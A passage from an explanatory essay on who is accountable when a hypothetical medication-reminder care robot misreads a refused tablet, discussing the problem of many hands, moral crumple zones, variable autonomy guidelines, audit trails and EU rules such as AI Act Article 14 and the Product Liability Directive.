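With a limit of three, the chance of a wrong reset is 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.06. Nobody could have predicted the mistake on day 4, but anyone who knew both the error rate and the limit could have predicted that nearly one in five users who missed ten doses would have their count wrongly reset. The maker knew the error rate, and the stakeholders chose the limit. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A developer can reduce it by making one person answerable, before the robot goes on sale, for how the parts work together.

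This doesn't remove the gap completely. The error rate comes from tests. If nobody in the tests hid a tablet in a napkin, the real rate may be much higher than anyone had reason to expect, so nobody may be to blame for the misreading. But the company still chose to sell a product whose mistakes it could not fully predict, which is a good reason to make it explain what happened and compensate the user.

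Madeleine Clare Elish raises the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators had misleading instruments.

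In the water-tablet case, the nurse is the obvious person to blame because her mistake is the easiest to find: the alert has a time on it and her name is on the rota. But she did not choose the limit, the label or the staffing, and an alert about a "non-critical" medicine gave her little reason to hurry. Frequent alerts also make people more likely to miss the important ones. The daughter could be blamed too, since she pressed the button marked "non-critical".

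A company that tries only to close the responsibility gap may make things worse for the nurse. It could assign a named person to every alert so that somebody is always responsible. But if that person lacks the time, information or authority to act, they become a crumple zone and take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

It is fairer to ask what each party could have known and changed at the time, and how hard that would have been. The developer could have found the late call by testing the rule on a list of eleven refusals, and could have had a pharmacist, instead of a relative, confirm which medicines were critical. The provider could have checked whether one nurse could handle the alerts. On these facts, both are more accountable than the nurse. This would change if her shift had been quiet and the alert had named the drug and mentioned heart failure. Elish's argument does not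 rule out that an operator can be at fault.

### When the robot's autonomy changes during use

So far, the division of work has stayed the same from day 1 to day 17. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers on robots whose level of autonomy changes while they operate. One of their examples is a medication robot that gives some users only spoken reminders, but moves around the house and does more for people with dementia. It might also take on more as a person's condition gets worse. They warn that too little autonomy could lead to missed medicine and too much could take away the user's sense of independence.

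In some of these designs only a person can change the robot's autonomy, in others only the software can, and in others either can. The changes can be planned beforehand or made in response to events. A fixed plan is easier to fit to legal limits but can't adapt to unforeseen situations. Reinmund and colleagues point out that if changes are made on the spot, a person may be unprepared when the robot hands back control, or may take over a task she isn't suited to. They prefer that designers fix some behaviour in advance and leave the rest adjustable.

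They offer eleven guidelines. Seven concern how a team works:

- Choose a set of ethical principles for robots.
- Decide what the robot is for, including goals beyond performance.
- Identify stakeholders other than users.
- Assess ethical risks.
- Recruit study participants who represent those stakeholders.
- Plan the research with them.
- Evaluate the robot with both measurements and interviews.

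The other four concern the robot itself:

- Match the choice of who can change its autonomy to the setting.
- Let people adjust specific functions instead of the whole robot.
- Allow flexible changes.
- Choose suitable triggers for a change, bearing in mind that the sensors behind them may invade people's privacy.

Several of these guidelines would have helped in the water-tablet case. A team that looked for stakeholders beyond the user would probably have found the nurse and asked her how many alerts she could handle. But the guidelines come from a literature review, and no study has tested whether a team that follows all eleven builds a safer care robot. The research behind them is also narrow. In the papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, participants acted only as operators and were mostly students or members of the research team. Most experiments took place in simulations or artificial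 settings.

The guidelines also don't settle who is accountable after a change. Suppose the robot had decided on day 5 that the user was becoming forgetful, and moved from reporting every refusal to handling refusals itself. The nurse would have had no reason to suspect that refusals could now go unreported. Anyone who gains or loses a task through such a change should at least receive a message about it, and until she does, it seems unfair to hold her to her new role.

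### What an audit trail records and omits

Townsend and colleagues claim that turning a decision ladder into written rules gives a clear way to audit how a decision was made, what information it used and how the robot carried it out. Calinescu and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each rule becomes a guardrail that monitors the robot while it works, with explicit points for handling exceptions.

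This is an advantage over a robot that learned its whole behaviour from examples. An investigator could read in the log that the tablet was listed as non-critical, follow the count from day to day and see that the call came on day 15. She could also compare the code with the English rule and find the error that made the call a day late.

On day 4, however, the log contains only the word "taken". The rule depends on whether the user took her tablet, but it doesn't specify how the robot must find out. Calinescu and colleagues deliberately leave this open because a robot may learn the same fact in many ways. They list linking abstract norms to low-level robot actions as an unsolved engineering problem.

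Reinmund and colleagues are exploring a device called an ethical black box, which would help. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it continuously stores what the robot senses and does, along with relevant information about its internal state. An investigator could then look at the pictures from day 4 and see the napkin, but might still not know why the software misread them. The recorder would also film the user eating and perhaps dressing, so she might reasonably want it to delete its pictures after a week. If it did, the evidence would be gone by the time she reached hospital, 13 days after the misreading.

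The log also doesn't record why the limit is ten. Townsend and colleagues want stakeholders to choose as though they didn't know their own place in society, so that any of them might turn out to be the patient. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. They also want the discussion to leave a record. The code alone doesn't show whether a group of patients debated the limit or one engineer chose it.

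An audit trail for the limit would therefore need a second document listing who took part, who objected, what reasons they gave and who may change the number. It would also need every earlier version of the rule. Engineers can revise Calinescu and colleagues' guardrails without retraining the robot, so the rule on day 15 may differ from the one on day 1.

The robot automatically logs the nurse's actions to the second, but without that document there may be no record of the meeting where the limit was chosen. An investigator who relies on the log will learn most about the person with the least power, which is how that person becomes a crumple zone, blamed for a decision others made.

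### What EU law requires

The European Union has passed three sets of rules that are relevant to such a case, but none of them fully applies to a robot sold in October 2026. The table also includes the main international safety standard, which is voluntary.

| Rules | Assistive robots covered | What they require | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Those with high-risk AI | People can understand, override and stop the AI | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
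| Machinery Regulation | Those with powered moving parts | The robot keeps to its set task and space, and records safety decisions | 20 January 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | All, including their software | The manufacturer compensates people whom a defect injures | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Non-medical service robots | The robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk | The 2014 edition, with a revision awaiting approval |

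**Article 14 of the AI Act** requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. A separate article requires deployers, such as care homes, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses Elish's worry, because a care home could not just add the alerts to an overworked nurse's duties. But someone who uses a robot privately at home doesn't count as a deployer, so nobody in the daughter's position has a duty to arrange proper oversight.

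These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Its stated reasons included late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

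Many assistive robots may not fall under Article 14. AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. A robot that injects insulin would probably qualify, but a feeding arm may belong to the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers can largely assess themselves. The European Union also narrowed "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience doesn't count, and the provider states the purpose. A company might therefore avoid some duties by selling its refusal counter as a reminder rather than as protection against missed doses.

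The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so a robot that judges from the user's face whether she is distressed could come under Article 14 from December 2027, whatever kind of product it is. For a robot that is machinery and not a medical device, whether Article 14 applies depends on which of the Act's two lists includes the machinery rules. They were originally on the list of laws that apply together with the Act, but the Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation. Products on the other list mostly follow their own sector's law, which is to adopt equivalent requirements eventually.

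Article 14 also doesn't address the conflict in the medicine case. Like the ten-point automation scale, it doesn't distinguish the user from other people who can override the machine. A nurse could therefore use her power to stop an injection or to overrule the robot's acceptance of a refusal, and only the law on consent prevents the second use.

**The Machinery Regulation** replaces a directive from 2006 and deals more directly with movement. A robot whose behaviour develops through learning must not act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Where relevant, it must also communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. Software that performs a safety function must keep data on its safety decisions for a year. If the refusal counter were such a function, this would cover the 17 days of the water-tablet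 case. But manufacturers keep this data to show the authorities that the machine complies, so the Regulation doesn't entitle the user's family to see it.

ISO 13482 is the safety standard for robots that work closely with people outside industry. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including ones that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people. It requires manufacturers to keep the risk from wrong autonomous decisions acceptable, but it doesn't specify whose values determine which decisions are wrong. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval, but Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 edition. The new text excludes medical robots, so a robot sold to treat an illness or compensate for a disability may fall outside it. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* describes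 a 2024 draft that also contained no requirements for transporting people.

Two-legged robots can fall when their power is cut, so a stop button, the simplest form of human control, could injure someone whose arm the robot is holding. A separate standard for machines that must keep their balance is due around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), but it is for industrial robots.

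The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't at fault. The user would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. A court can order the company to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the robot didn't meet mandatory safety requirements. This largely avoids the responsibility gap, because the user doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the misreading on day 4.

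The late call and the misread tablet are the user's best arguments. The limit of ten is harder to attack, because a court would have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect, given the users the robot is for. The daughter's entry isn't a defect in itself, though a confusing set-up screen might be. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the user. The manufacturer could argue that it should pay less because the user hid a tablet, if a court considered that a fault. Claims against the nurse or her employer would depend on national law.

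The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. If the robot had instead forced the tablet on the user and her health had improved, she would have no claim under the Directive. She would have to rely on national law against unlawful force, and show which of the people behind the robot had used that force.
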